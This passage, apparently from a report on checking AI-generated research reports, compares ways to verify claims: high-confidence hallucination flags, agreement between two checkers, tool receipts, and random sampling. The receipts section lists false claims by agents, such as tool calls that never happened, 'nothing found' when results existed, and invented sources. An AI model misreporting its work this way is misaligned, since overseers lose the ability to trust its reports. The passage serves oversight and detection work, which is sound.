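
Reporting only high-confidence flags has the most support. When VeriTrail required three consecutive verdicts against a claim, far more of its flags were correct, though it caught fewer errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags from an experiment with four arms, of which 284 were real hallucinations and 235 were the checker's own mistakes. The flags covered 160 distinct items, and 59 of those were real hallucinations. A reader who checked only the 55 items flagged in all four arms would have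 found 31 of the 59. That means 56% of those items were real hallucinations, compared with 26% of the items flagged in just one arm.

Another option is to report only the claims that two checkers both flag. If each checker is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, this reduces the 28 false alarms in the Norvik report to about 3. If their errors overlap as much as Liu and colleagues found for GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's judge, about 19 would remain.

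With logs, a checker can look up whether a claim is true instead of having to judge it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes software that issues a receipt whenever an agent uses a tool, recording details such as the number of results. A checker called NabaOS compares the agent's claims with the receipts. If the agent says a search found nothing about Norvik's prices and the receipt lists four results, the claim is false. The table compares NabaOS with a check for self-consistency.

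| Type of false claim | Caught with receipts | Caught by self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94% | 38% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91% | 35% |
| Wrong number of results | 88% | 52% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82% | 55% |
| Invented source | 78% | 48% |

Receipts work best for claims that a lookup can confirm or refute. For inferences, the checker relies partly on the agent to label its own statements correctly. These figures also cover only detection rates, and checking a long log requires a low false-alarm rate too.

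The best evidence for checking text as it is written concerns faults that a program can verify, such as dead links, which urlhealth nearly eliminated for the larger models. Stopping an answer whenever a probe signaled doubt discarded too many correct answers, and a model checks its own long draft poorly when it only rereads it.

Checking a random sample needs no special method, and its accuracy follows from ordinary statistics. If a person carefully checks 60 of the 300 Norvik claims, the sample will contain about three of the 15 errors. The estimated error rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a report with 5% unsupported claims from one with 25%, but it leaves about 12 errors unfound.
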